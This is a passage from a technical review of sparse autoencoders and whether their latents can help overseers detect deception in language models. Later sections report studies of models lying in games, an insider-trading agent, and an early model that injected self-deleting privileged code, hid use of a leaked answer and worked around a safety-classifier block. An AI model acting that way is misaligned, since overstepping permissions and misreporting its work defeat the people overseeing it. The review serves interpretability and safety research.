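The simplest remedy is to make every latent read and write along the same vector. In the proof, the general latent reads along $p-\delta c$ and writes $p$, so this constraint forces $\delta$ to be zero. The constraint removes absorption in toy models. But when ten concepts share nine dimensions, the reconstruction is no longer perfect, because a latent can't adjust its reading direction to avoid interference from other concepts. The toy results also don't show that the constraint would work in a language model with thousands of overlapping concepts.

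Matryoshka SAEs, the nested dictionaries from the previous section, discourage these gaps. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Suppose the female-words latent is in the first group and the "Lily" latent is in a later one. If the female-words latent did not fire on "Lily", the first group would have no latent to represent the name, and the loss would rise. A Matryoshka SAE for the children's-story model kept a latent for female names without these gaps, alongside separate latents for Lily and Sue.

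The table shows absorption rates for first letters from three experiments on Gemma 2 2B. The first column comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the second from *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), and the third from Jin and colleagues. Because the dictionaries differ in training and sparsity, only figures in the same column are comparable.

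| Dictionary | 40 active latents | 50 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 49% | 51.4% | 19.1% |
| Matryoshka | 5% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Penalty on similar entries (OrtSAE) | – | – | 8.2% |
| Consistency penalty (C2R) | – | – | 6.6% |
| One parent per latent (HSAE) | – | 10.2% | – |
| Several parents per latent (AG-SAE) | – | 9.2% | – |

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption, but they take about 50% longer to train and reconstruct activations slightly less well. With 40 active latents, they explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard dictionary. On synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that Matryoshka latents matched the concepts best of the five SAE types it tested, despite poor reconstruction. Their advantage shrank when few latents were active at a time, apparently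 because some latents never became active.

This protection depends on the general latent being in an earlier group than the latents that might absorb it. Early groups are small, and the concepts that most reduce the error should fill them. Deceptive intent is probably rare in ordinary training text, so its general latent might end up in the last group with the latents for specific kinds of deception. Nothing in the nested loss would then stop them from absorbing it. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore have a low absorption rate for letters and still have gaps in its deception latent.

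Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over many tokens. They pair each latent with the one whose dictionary entry is most similar, treat each latent's values over a batch of tokens as a vector, and add the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose P appears alone on four tokens and with C on a fifth, and all dictionary entries have length 1. Without absorption, the general latent has the value 1 on all five tokens and the narrow latent has the value 1 on the fifth, so the lengths add up to $\sqrt5+1\approx3.24$. With full absorption, the general latent has the value 1 on the first four tokens and the narrow latent has the value $\sqrt2$ on the fifth, so the lengths add up to $\sqrt4+\sqrt2\approx3.41$. Absorption therefore increases this penalty, although it reduces the ordinary sum of values from 6 to 5.41. The method multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine between the two entries, so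 unrelated latents with perpendicular entries incur no penalty.

The lengths favour separation only if the parent appears often enough without the child. Jin and colleagues derived a condition for this and found that it held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. The penalty did not harm reconstruction at the strength they chose, but began to when they doubled it. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. This is a concern for deception because an overseer needs to distinguish lying, bluffing and writing a dishonest character, which might well have similar directions.

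### Latents with several parents

Some SAEs learn an explicit tree of latents in which each has at most one parent. Deceptive intent doesn't fit such a tree, since it has at least two parts. Shen and colleagues let a latent have any number of parents. Their method proposes a whole set of parents for each latent and keeps the set only if the parents are usually active when the child is, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child still improves the reconstruction once the parents are included. In a toy model with 24 concepts, eight of which had two parents, the method identified every set of parents. Two tree-based methods found none of the two-parent sets, as one would expect.

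One of the latents Shen and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B behaves almost exactly like a conjunction. It responds to references to an appellant in a lawsuit, and its three parents respond to the language of appeals courts, to forms of the word "appeal", and to terms for the parties in a case. The child was active at 484 positions and all three parents were active together at 448, with 442 positions in common. The child was active at no more than 38% of the positions where any given parent was. Shen and colleagues don't report a deception latent of this kind, which would be ideal for an overseer because it would mark the combination while the latents for the parts stayed active too.

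Their method also uses the parents to repair absorption. It splits a child's dictionary entry into the parts along its parents' entries and a remainder, then moves those parts back to the parents. A single round on a finished dictionary reduced complete absorption from 38.9% to 27.6%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity. However, the method makes training more complicated, because it has to rebuild the whole graph of parents after each round of changes to the dictionary.

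The first test for parents may explain why so much absorption remained after that round. It requires the parents to be active when the child is, but under complete absorption a parent is inactive in exactly those cases. The method should therefore work best for repairing partial gaps, or gaps that affect only some of a child's occurrences. If a bluff latent fired on every bluff and the general deception latent fired on none, the test as described would not identify the general latent as a parent of the bluff latent.

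## Omission: concepts that get no latent

After splitting or absorption, the dictionary still contains the information about a concept, even if an overseer has trouble finding it. But a dictionary may also have no latent for a concept, and no small set of latents that together track it. This can happen when the concept is rare in the SAE's training text, its signal is weak, or its geometry doesn't suit that type of SAE.

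### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary of 34 million latents in 2024, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had the model label each one. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept.

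They also studied 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

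Text about lying is common, so this rule gives no reason to expect a dictionary to lack a latent for it. The case an overseer cares about, an assistant knowingly misleading its user, is probably much rarer in web text. A dictionary could therefore have latents for lies in novels and politics but none for the assistant's own lies.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE's training text or the model's own was responsible, because the two were very similar. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* separates them by training two SAEs on the same small chat model, one on the Pile (a large general text collection) and one on chatbot conversations. The test was to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", which is its average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than one latent from the chat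 SAE. The Pile latent closest to refusal seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". On chat text, the two SAEs explained 75% and 81% of the variance, so variance explained, the usual score, reflected little of the difference. The experiment covered only one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

The gap was smaller in Gemma. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for an SAE trained on the base model and 0.98 after further training on chat data. *SAFER* (2025) applies SAEs to reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The SAE was worse at extracting safety-relevant latents without its extra training on safety data.

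An overseer who wants a latent for an assistant's lies should therefore include many such lies in the SAE's training text. Collecting those examples gives up part of the SAE's advantage over a probe, and including them may still not be enough. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Further training on chat data improved their SAEs, but adding the prompts they used to train their probes made no significant difference.

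A latent may also be missing by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred when training began from different random weights. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement, but in a far smaller dictionary for GPT-2. One should look for a concept in several dictionaries before concluding that an SAE cannot learn it.

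### Weak signals

A common concept can still go without a latent if it adds little to the activation. Suppose it adds $g\,w$, where $w$ is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary, and $g$ is the concept's strength. If a latent with entry $w$ has the value $s$, the loss along this direction under an L1 penalty is

$$(g-s)^2+\lambda s.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $-2(g-s)+\lambda$, which is zero at $s=g-\lambda/2$. A latent's value can't be negative, so when $g$ is below $\lambda/2$ the best value is zero, and the SAE has a lower loss if it leaves the concept out. With $\lambda=0.4$, the threshold is 0.2, so an isolated interaction term of strength 0.1 would get no latent, while one of strength 0.5 could get a latent with the value 0.3.

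Leaving the concept out costs $g^2$, and including it costs $\lambda g-\lambda^2/4$, so the latent saves $(g-\lambda/2)^2$ each time the concept appears. If it appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the average saving is

$$p\,(g-\lambda/2)^2.$$

A concept that is both weak and rare is therefore especially unlikely to get a latent. With $\lambda=0.4$, a latent for a concept of strength 1 reduces the loss by 0.64 each time the concept appears, compared with 0.09 for a concept of strength 0.5. The weaker concept must appear about seven times as often for its latent to reduce the total loss by the same amount.

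Other SAEs have different thresholds. In a JumpReLU SAE, each active latent adds the same penalty $\lambda$ whatever its value, so using a latent lowers the loss when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no penalty but keeps only the $k$ largest latent values on each token, so it omits a weak concept whenever enough stronger ones are present.

Since most of the XORs that Marks studied must be much weaker than their parts, few such interactions would get their own latents. But an interaction never appears without its parts, so a latent for the whole combination can represent it. Suppose a dictionary already has a latent for lies that points along $u+v$, the directions for "takes this to be false" and "wants this believed". Changing its direction to $u+v+g\,w$, which includes the interaction, reduces the error by $g^2$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda(\sqrt{2+g^2}-\sqrt2)$. With $\lambda=0.4$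 and $g=0.1$, the change reduces the error by 0.01 and raises the penalty by about 0.0014. It lowers the loss for every $g$ above zero, provided the latent was already worth activating.

If the dictionary has separate latents for $u$ and $v$ instead, a weak interaction disappears from the reconstruction. An overseer could still flag most lies by checking whether both latents are active, but the lost interaction might have helped distinguish lies from cases like the doctor's remark about antibiotics.

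Interference from other active concepts can make even a strong signal hard for a latent to read. The limit that Garg and colleagues proved for linear readers barely changes when the reader also has an offset and an activation function, as an SAE latent does.

### Concepts with an awkward shape

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, all the activations that switch on a given latent lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* points out that such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents, so the regions where latents are active have more flexible shapes. But TopK latents separate concepts by angle, and the SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, regardless of how many dimensions a concept needs.

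The paper tested these limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with a perfect F1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no latent had an F1 above 0.5 for a cluster nearer the origin that no line could separate. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

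The paper's alternative, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned prototypes. It had latents with a perfect F1 for both kinds of cluster, and for the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. The concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, but a single reply can be a lie, a sales pitch and a sentence in French at once, so the results may not hold for deception in a large language model.

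A search for one latent per concept could mistake a concept shared among many latents for one the SAE omitted. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as years, temperatures and colours, which lie along curves or curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In principle, a few latents that span the right dimensions could reconstruct such a curve. But in the five types of SAE they trained, the reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond that number. Some latents for years responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The SAEs still reconstructed the curve, but spread it across many partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*.

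To regroup such latents, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents activate together and which exclude one another. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their dictionary entries did not recover the known groups. This limits the check suggested earlier for split concepts, because latents with dissimilar entries may still belong to one curved concept. Bhalla and colleagues call their method an unreliable workaround, since some latents respond to mixtures of concepts.

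### Dictionaries with interaction terms

Another remedy is to let the decoder represent interactions directly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the ordinary encoder but added terms for pairs and triples of latents to the reconstruction. With pairs only, it has the form

$$\hat h=d_0+\sum_i s_i d_i+\sum_{i,j}s_i s_j\,b_{ij},$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the vector added when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. A separate vector for every pair would require far too many parameters, so the method builds them all from a small number of shared components. A combination then needs no latent of its own. If "takes this to be false" and "wants this believed" each had a latent, their interaction would appear in $b_{ij}$, and an overseer could monitor the product of the two values.

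The F1 of single-latent classifiers rose by about 8 points on average across four models and three types of SAE. The gains exceeded 10 points in GPT-2 but were as small as 0.7 in one Gemma comparison. Such small differences mean little, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that even the most reliable metric it tested separates variants of the same architecture poorly.

Interaction strength barely correlated with how often the two latents were active together (0.06), so the new terms do more than record frequent pairs. One interaction joins "star" and "coffee" in text about Starbucks. But when Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards such combinations, they added the two latents' ordinary entries, $d_i+d_j$. The steering worked better than with a standard SAE, but it did not test the interaction vectors.

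The reconstruction error fell in only three of the 12 comparisons. If missing interactions caused much of the error in ordinary dictionaries, one would expect a larger improvement, although the shared components may have been too few to capture them. The experiments also used models of at most about 2 billion parameters, and none were about deception.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error $h-\hat h$ contains whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct, but its size is a poor guide to what is missing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A few extremely large values, which help the model direct its attention, cause this. SAEs reconstruct the direction almost perfectly, which inflates their scores. If it holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that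 explains 99.7% of the total can still miss 30% of the remaining variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that any single latent holds a concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a simple linear autoencoder. Rotating the axes of its latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a probe that reads all the latents loses no accuracy. But a concept that one latent held before the rotation may be spread over many afterward.

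*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measures how much of the reconstruction error is a linear function of the original activation. For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the best linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. The error's squared length was easier to predict, at 70% to 95%.

If an SAE omits a concept entirely, ignoring its direction $w$, the error along $w$ is $(w\cdot h)\,w$, which is linear in $h$. If a latent misses only the weak cases of its concept, the error vanishes once the signal passes the latent's threshold, so no linear map can reproduce it exactly. In middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. This suggests that the concepts larger dictionaries pick up had been in the linear part. Engels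 and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the linear part left less unexplained (54% against 59%), and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret.

Nonlinear error differs from nonlinear mixing. An interaction term $g\,ab\,w$ is nonlinear in $a$ and $b$, but a reader can recover it from the activation along $w$, so omitting it leaves linear error. Some of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE, whose reconstruction is a nonlinear function of the activation. A slower method of choosing the latent values reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a poor encoder probably doesn't explain all of it.

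### A test for omission

To show that a dictionary omits a concept, one can train three linear probes on the same labelled examples. The probe on the activation $h$ should succeed, the probe on the reconstruction $\hat h$ should fail, and the probe on the error $h-\hat h$ should succeed. For any fixed direction $w$,

$$w\cdot h=w\cdot\hat h+w\cdot(h-\hat h),$$

so one can also split an existing probe's reading into the part that the SAE keeps and the part that it loses.

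A probe could detect a concept in the error even if the concept has a perfect latent, because the L1 penalty makes the best value for an isolated latent $\lambda/2$ lower than the concept's true strength. Success on the error is therefore not enough by itself to show that a concept has no latent. A probe on the reconstruction can also mislead, since it can succeed by using topic or tone after the concept itself is lost. The test therefore needs examples from settings that were not used to train the probes.

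Smith and colleagues ran the first two parts for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested them on others. The probe on the activation had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The AUROC of the probe on the reconstruction was only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks. With a dictionary trained further on chat data, the second gap was 0.039. The reconstruction had lost some, but far from all, of the information that mattered for generalization. A single latent did much worse, and probes needed about 20 latents to fit the training examples. Harmful intent therefore seems to have been spread over many latents and partly lost, rather than omitted entirely. The team did not probe the error, which would have helped show where the missing information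 went.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a longer series of probes, on the activation, the full reconstruction, all the latents, and the best five, two and one latents. Adding a probe on the reconstruction error helps separate omission from the other failures.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | A few latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | fail | omission |
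| succeeds | succeeds | either | fail | concept spread over many latents |
| succeeds | succeeds | either | succeed | usable latents, perhaps with wrong labels |
| fails | fails | fails | fail | no usable direction found |

Many results will fall between these rows, as harmful intent did. The last row includes concepts that the model represents only as conjunctions. For these concepts, one can repeat the test within each context, where a probe on the activation succeeds. A probe on all the latents is also worth trying across contexts, because it may succeed even when the probe on the activation fails, as in the earlier XOR example.

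## What dictionaries have shown about deception

Most studies of deception latents do not test whether a dictionary lacks a latent for deception. Researchers choose latents by their labels or by comparing two sets of texts, then check whether those latents are active when a model deceives. The results seem to conflict. Latents with "deception" in their labels were mostly inactive in a lying game, but latents for concealment and manipulation activated when one of Anthropic's models broke rules and hid what it had done.

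### Silent latents in a lying game

In the game based on Secret Hitler, DeLeeuw and colleagues found another latent, labeled "misinformation in news contexts", that was inactive in most of the lies.

Labels like these mostly name subjects. A latent that activates on passages about betrayal will be labeled "deception and betrayal" whether the writers were lying or reporting on a lie. A player who falsely declares "I am a Liberal" writes a campaign speech that doesn't mention deceit, so a latent for the subject of deception should not be expected to activate, and it may be useless to an overseer even if its label is accurate.

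The silence is also weak evidence of omission because the search covered so little. The first dictionary the team used has about 16,000 latents, and they report on five. Any of the others might track lying under a label that no one would think to search for. Showing omission would require finding that no single latent or small set of latents separates lies from honest statements.

That comparison needs honest statements from the same game, which the study lacks. The latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably, but it might also have activated for an honest player, because the prompt is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties. One could test this by assigning the model to the Liberals, keeping the rest of the transcript the same, and having the model say "I am a Liberal" sincerely. A latent that is active in both versions tracks the game, while one that is active only for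 the Fascist Leader might track the lie.

The same labelled latents also did not activate on some transcripts in which a trading agent hides its use of inside information from its managers. But GPT-4 had produced those transcripts in an earlier experiment, and the team used a dictionary for Gemma, so the latents could at best have shown that Gemma detected another model's lie.

### Steering more than a hundred latents

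DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by *steering*, or raising and lowering a latent's influence while the model writes. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary from the company Goodfire, with a control running from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (the maximum). The teams in this version were snails and slugs, to avoid politics, and the model secretly led the slugs. It still claimed to be a snail when the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1, and also at +1. The team tried over 100 hand-picked latents, and suppressing any single deception latent did not make the model honest. Suppressing "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the control itself worked.

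An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent. Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty admissions in the style of a public apology. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced no lie. The last two cases suggest that the labels are misleading, since one describes grammar and the other describes the victims of deceit. Neither case is strong evidence, because the team ran few trials and extreme steering can disturb much more than the labelled concept.

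The failure to stop the lies is consistent with more than one explanation. After splitting or absorption, other latents would still supply the direction for deceptive intent. Alternatively, the model might claim to be a snail without using any representation of deceit.

### What the insider-trading test separated

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that invite a model to trade on inside information and sorted the replies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups: those that executed a trade, those that found a trade but didn't execute it, and all others, which they called refusals. They then plotted the latent values with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters with dictionaries for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model.

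The team contrasts this success with the failure of the labelled latents in the game. If the clusters had separated lies from honest replies, that would have been evidence that the latents were mislabelled rather than that the dictionary had omitted deceptive intent. A dictionary with no trace of deceptive intent could have separated the two only through something that accompanied the intent.

But the clusters separate trading from refusing. An agent that trades on inside information breaks the law, but it deceives someone only if it then hides its reason for the trade, and the three groups don't show whether it did. The latents that differed most between trades and refusals were labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A program that checked each reply for an order to buy shares might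 have separated the trades from the refusals just as well.

The team also did not test the chosen latents on new replies. With about 65,000 latents, some 3,000 should differ between any two groups at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A chart of the largest differences will therefore look orderly even if none of them would appear again in new replies. The experiment gives no good reason to think the dictionaries contain a signal for deception, but it isn't evidence against one either.

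### Latents that activated during cover-ups

Anthropic chose its latents by comparing examples, which avoids depending on labels. The dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline selected latents, and staff added others they had noticed while investigating particular transcripts.

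The best evidence comes from two episodes in which early versions of the model covered something up. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to inject code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and latents for strategic manipulation were active while it ran the clean-up.

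In the other episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing where it came from, and widened its confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation activated as the model chose the interval.

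This sequence is a partial control that the game lacked, because the latents distinguished an apparent accident from a cover-up within one transcript. But they added little to what a reader could have seen in the transcript. The model had called its exploit "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how plausible its interval would look, so the latents may have been responding to those words.

Another case is harder to explain by the wording of the text. A safety classifier had blocked Claude from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. Claude agreed with the block, then left a gap in the script and a comment telling the user to add the flag at launch. As it wrote the comment, latents for evasion and secrecy activated, although the text mentioned neither. Yet a second tool, a model that describes activations in words, indicated that Claude regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic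 concludes that the latents tracked the circumvention of a check, not a belief that circumventing it was wrong.

A model can work around a restriction without intending to deceive anyone. An active "secrecy" latent is a good reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't establish that the model aimed to mislead anyone. In one transcript, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing activated because the model planned to empty files it could not delete. A bug had made the deletion tool unavailable, and emptying the files was a valid solution.

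### The effect of amplifying a latent

Anthropic's steering experiments suggest why a latent can be hard to interpret even when its label is right. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it did not have. Subtracting the direction of an "unsafe and risky code" latent made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount of it also reduced the search, but because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

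In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic repeatedly saw strong amplification of latents linked to overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour suppress the associated action. Its explanation is that such latents represent both an action and disapproval of it, so a little amplification makes the action more salient while a lot triggers a refusal.

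If this is right, suppressing a "deception" latent could remove a model's reason to hold back along with the idea of deceiving. It would also make the snail experiment harder to interpret, because DeLeeuw and colleagues report results from the control's lowest and highest settings. A latent with a strong effect at intermediate settings might appear to have no effect, or even the opposite effect, at those extremes.

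Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So an overseer would have to repeat these tests on each new version of a model.

Anthropic reports which latents were active during the two cover-ups but does not report any steering, so the concealment latents may have accompanied the behaviour without contributing to it. Outsiders cannot check, because neither the model nor the dictionary is public. Anthropic also had no set of transcripts with known lies, which it would need to estimate how many lies the latents miss.

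The false alarms are easier to estimate, because the monitor's threshold is set so that each latent flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a cover-up and the latent catches every one, only about one in 100 flagged transcripts will contain a cover-up, so the later filtering matters as much as the latent does.

### Forty-three latents in a model that hides its aim

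Researchers can run stricter comparisons on open models, such as a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and to conceal this when questioned. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* builds on an earlier comparison of 3,573 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply conceals the model's objective and the other confesses it. Even after a strict correction for the number of latents tested, 43 latents were more active on the concealing replies.

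Hoffend then followed four of these latents through training. The model first learned about the flaws from synthetic documents, then learned to exploit them, and finally learned to resist interrogation through red-team training. The table shows each latent's average value on concealing replies minus its average on confessions.

| Latent | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After red-team training |
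|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 (unclear, perhaps "hide this") | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (deflecting with appreciation) | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (deflecting with a stock self-description) | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 (unclear) | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Because the replies were the same at every stage, the changes must come from the model. The two deflection latents distinguished concealment from confession only after red-team training. An overseer who chose latent 33404 after the first stage would have seen its signal fall by about 90% as the model learned to exploit its graders.

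It is less clear that any of these latents tracks an aim to deceive. Two of them respond to ways of changing the subject, and an assistant with nothing to hide may also answer a question about its objectives with a stock description of itself. The model also read each reply without the question, so the text did not show what the reply was concealing. The dataset's name suggests that the pairs came from the red-team training. If so, the final version may simply have learned to favour these concealing replies over these confessions.

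Hoffend acknowledges two technical problems. The statistical tests ignored the pairing of the replies, and the method averaged the activations over a whole reply before passing them to the SAE. Averaging can hide a brief signal. Suppose a latent's reading, before the cut-off at zero, is 3 on one token in a reply of 100 tokens and −0.1 on each of the others. Token by token, the latent is active once, at the moment that might matter most. But the reading on the average activation is

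$$\frac{3-99\times 0.1}{100}\approx -0.07,$$

so the latent appears silent. A signal that is weakly present throughout the reply would survive the averaging. The method therefore favours latents for style over latents for the few words in which a lie might happen.

Hoffend also tested whether the concealment was strategic by telling the model that reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers preferred some feature, such as bullet points. The model complied about equally often in each case (80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4%), so it did not treat reward models differently. This fits the idea that the concealment is a learned response, although following a stated preference differs from hiding a motive.

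### Testing whether a latent tracks a cue

Comparing two sets of texts to find latents for a concept can pick out latents that track some other difference between the sets rather than the intended concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is for latents that seem to represent reasoning. They selected latents that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of the words associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

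The remaining latents depended more on context, so the team had another language model look for counterexamples. It wrote texts that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate them. In a small experiment, steering the latents hardly affected scores on reasoning benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such results, which is that a sparsity penalty can favour a simple, stable cue over the more varied activity that makes up the behaviour. Suppose that reasoning always adds a cue of strength 0.5 to the activation, along with 25 perpendicular components of strength 0.2 whose signs change from case to case. Together the components have a length of $0.2\sqrt{25}=1$, twice that of the cue. But at the penalty weight from the earlier weak-signal example, $\lambda=0.4$, a signal must exceed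 0.2 to get a latent, so only the cue gets one. A single latent couldn't represent all the components at once either, because their combination keeps changing.

Lying has its own verbal cues, such as assurances of honesty. One of Gemma 2's false speeches in the game contains "Let me be unequivocally clear", and Claude Opus 4 promised to answer "directly and honestly" before lying. A latent for such assurances could separate these lies from frank admissions, but it would also activate when a sincere politician used the same phrases.

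The same tests would work on concealment latents. One could put a warm compliment in front of a full confession and see whether Hoffend's latent for appreciative deflection activates, or remove the compliment from a concealing reply and see whether the latent stops activating. Anthropic's permissions case would have passed a weak version of this test, because the secrecy latents activated without any words about secrecy, but one transcript is not enough to tell how often that happens.

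### Probes on activations and on latents

If the latents carry any information about a lie, a probe that can use all of them should find it. Moustafa and colleagues compared such probes, trained on a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents, with ordinary probes on the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. They trained both kinds on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench.

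They also estimated an upper limit for each kind. They appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" to each test example and took the activations at the last token. They then trained a new probe on half of the test examples and scored it on the other half. The table gives AUROCs for logistic probes.

| Kind of lie | Activations | Latents | Upper limit, activations | Upper limit, latents |
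|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| False denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes trained on the latents and probes trained on the activations both transferred badly to new kinds of lie, so the dictionary was not the main obstacle. When the probes were trained on the kind of lie they were tested on, those using latents did almost as well as those using activations. For these lies, the dictionary seems to keep nearly everything that a linear probe could use. This is better evidence against wholesale omission than the insider-trading clusters are.

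However, such a probe can combine weak signals from thousands of latents, and Moustafa and colleagues did not limit it to a few. The result could mean that a good deception latent has the wrong label, that deceptive intent is split over very many latents, or that the signal comes only from the topic or style of each dataset. Repeating the upper-limit test with one, five and twenty latents would help distinguish these explanations.

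The experiment also gives little evidence that sparse latents isolate deception more cleanly. The clearest gain was on the first kind of lie, where the AUROC of the crude probe that uses the difference between two averages rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Moustafa and colleagues point to some benefits on the two kinds that involve hazardous questions, but no AUROC there rose by more than 0.01.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind did limit the number of latents, although they studied harmful intent in users' requests rather than deception. Their test was demanding because some harmful requests were hidden inside jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. A latent that responds to dangerous subjects would wrongly flag those harmless requests, just as a latent for the subject of betrayal is little help in detecting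 whether the speaker is lying.

The probes on about 20 latents worked on new examples of the same types but did clearly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between these probes and an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues do not know whether the SAE failed to learn a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no such concept and the ordinary probe works by combining many others. Likewise, if an SAE has no latent for deceptive intent, the SAE may have missed the concept or the model may not have it.

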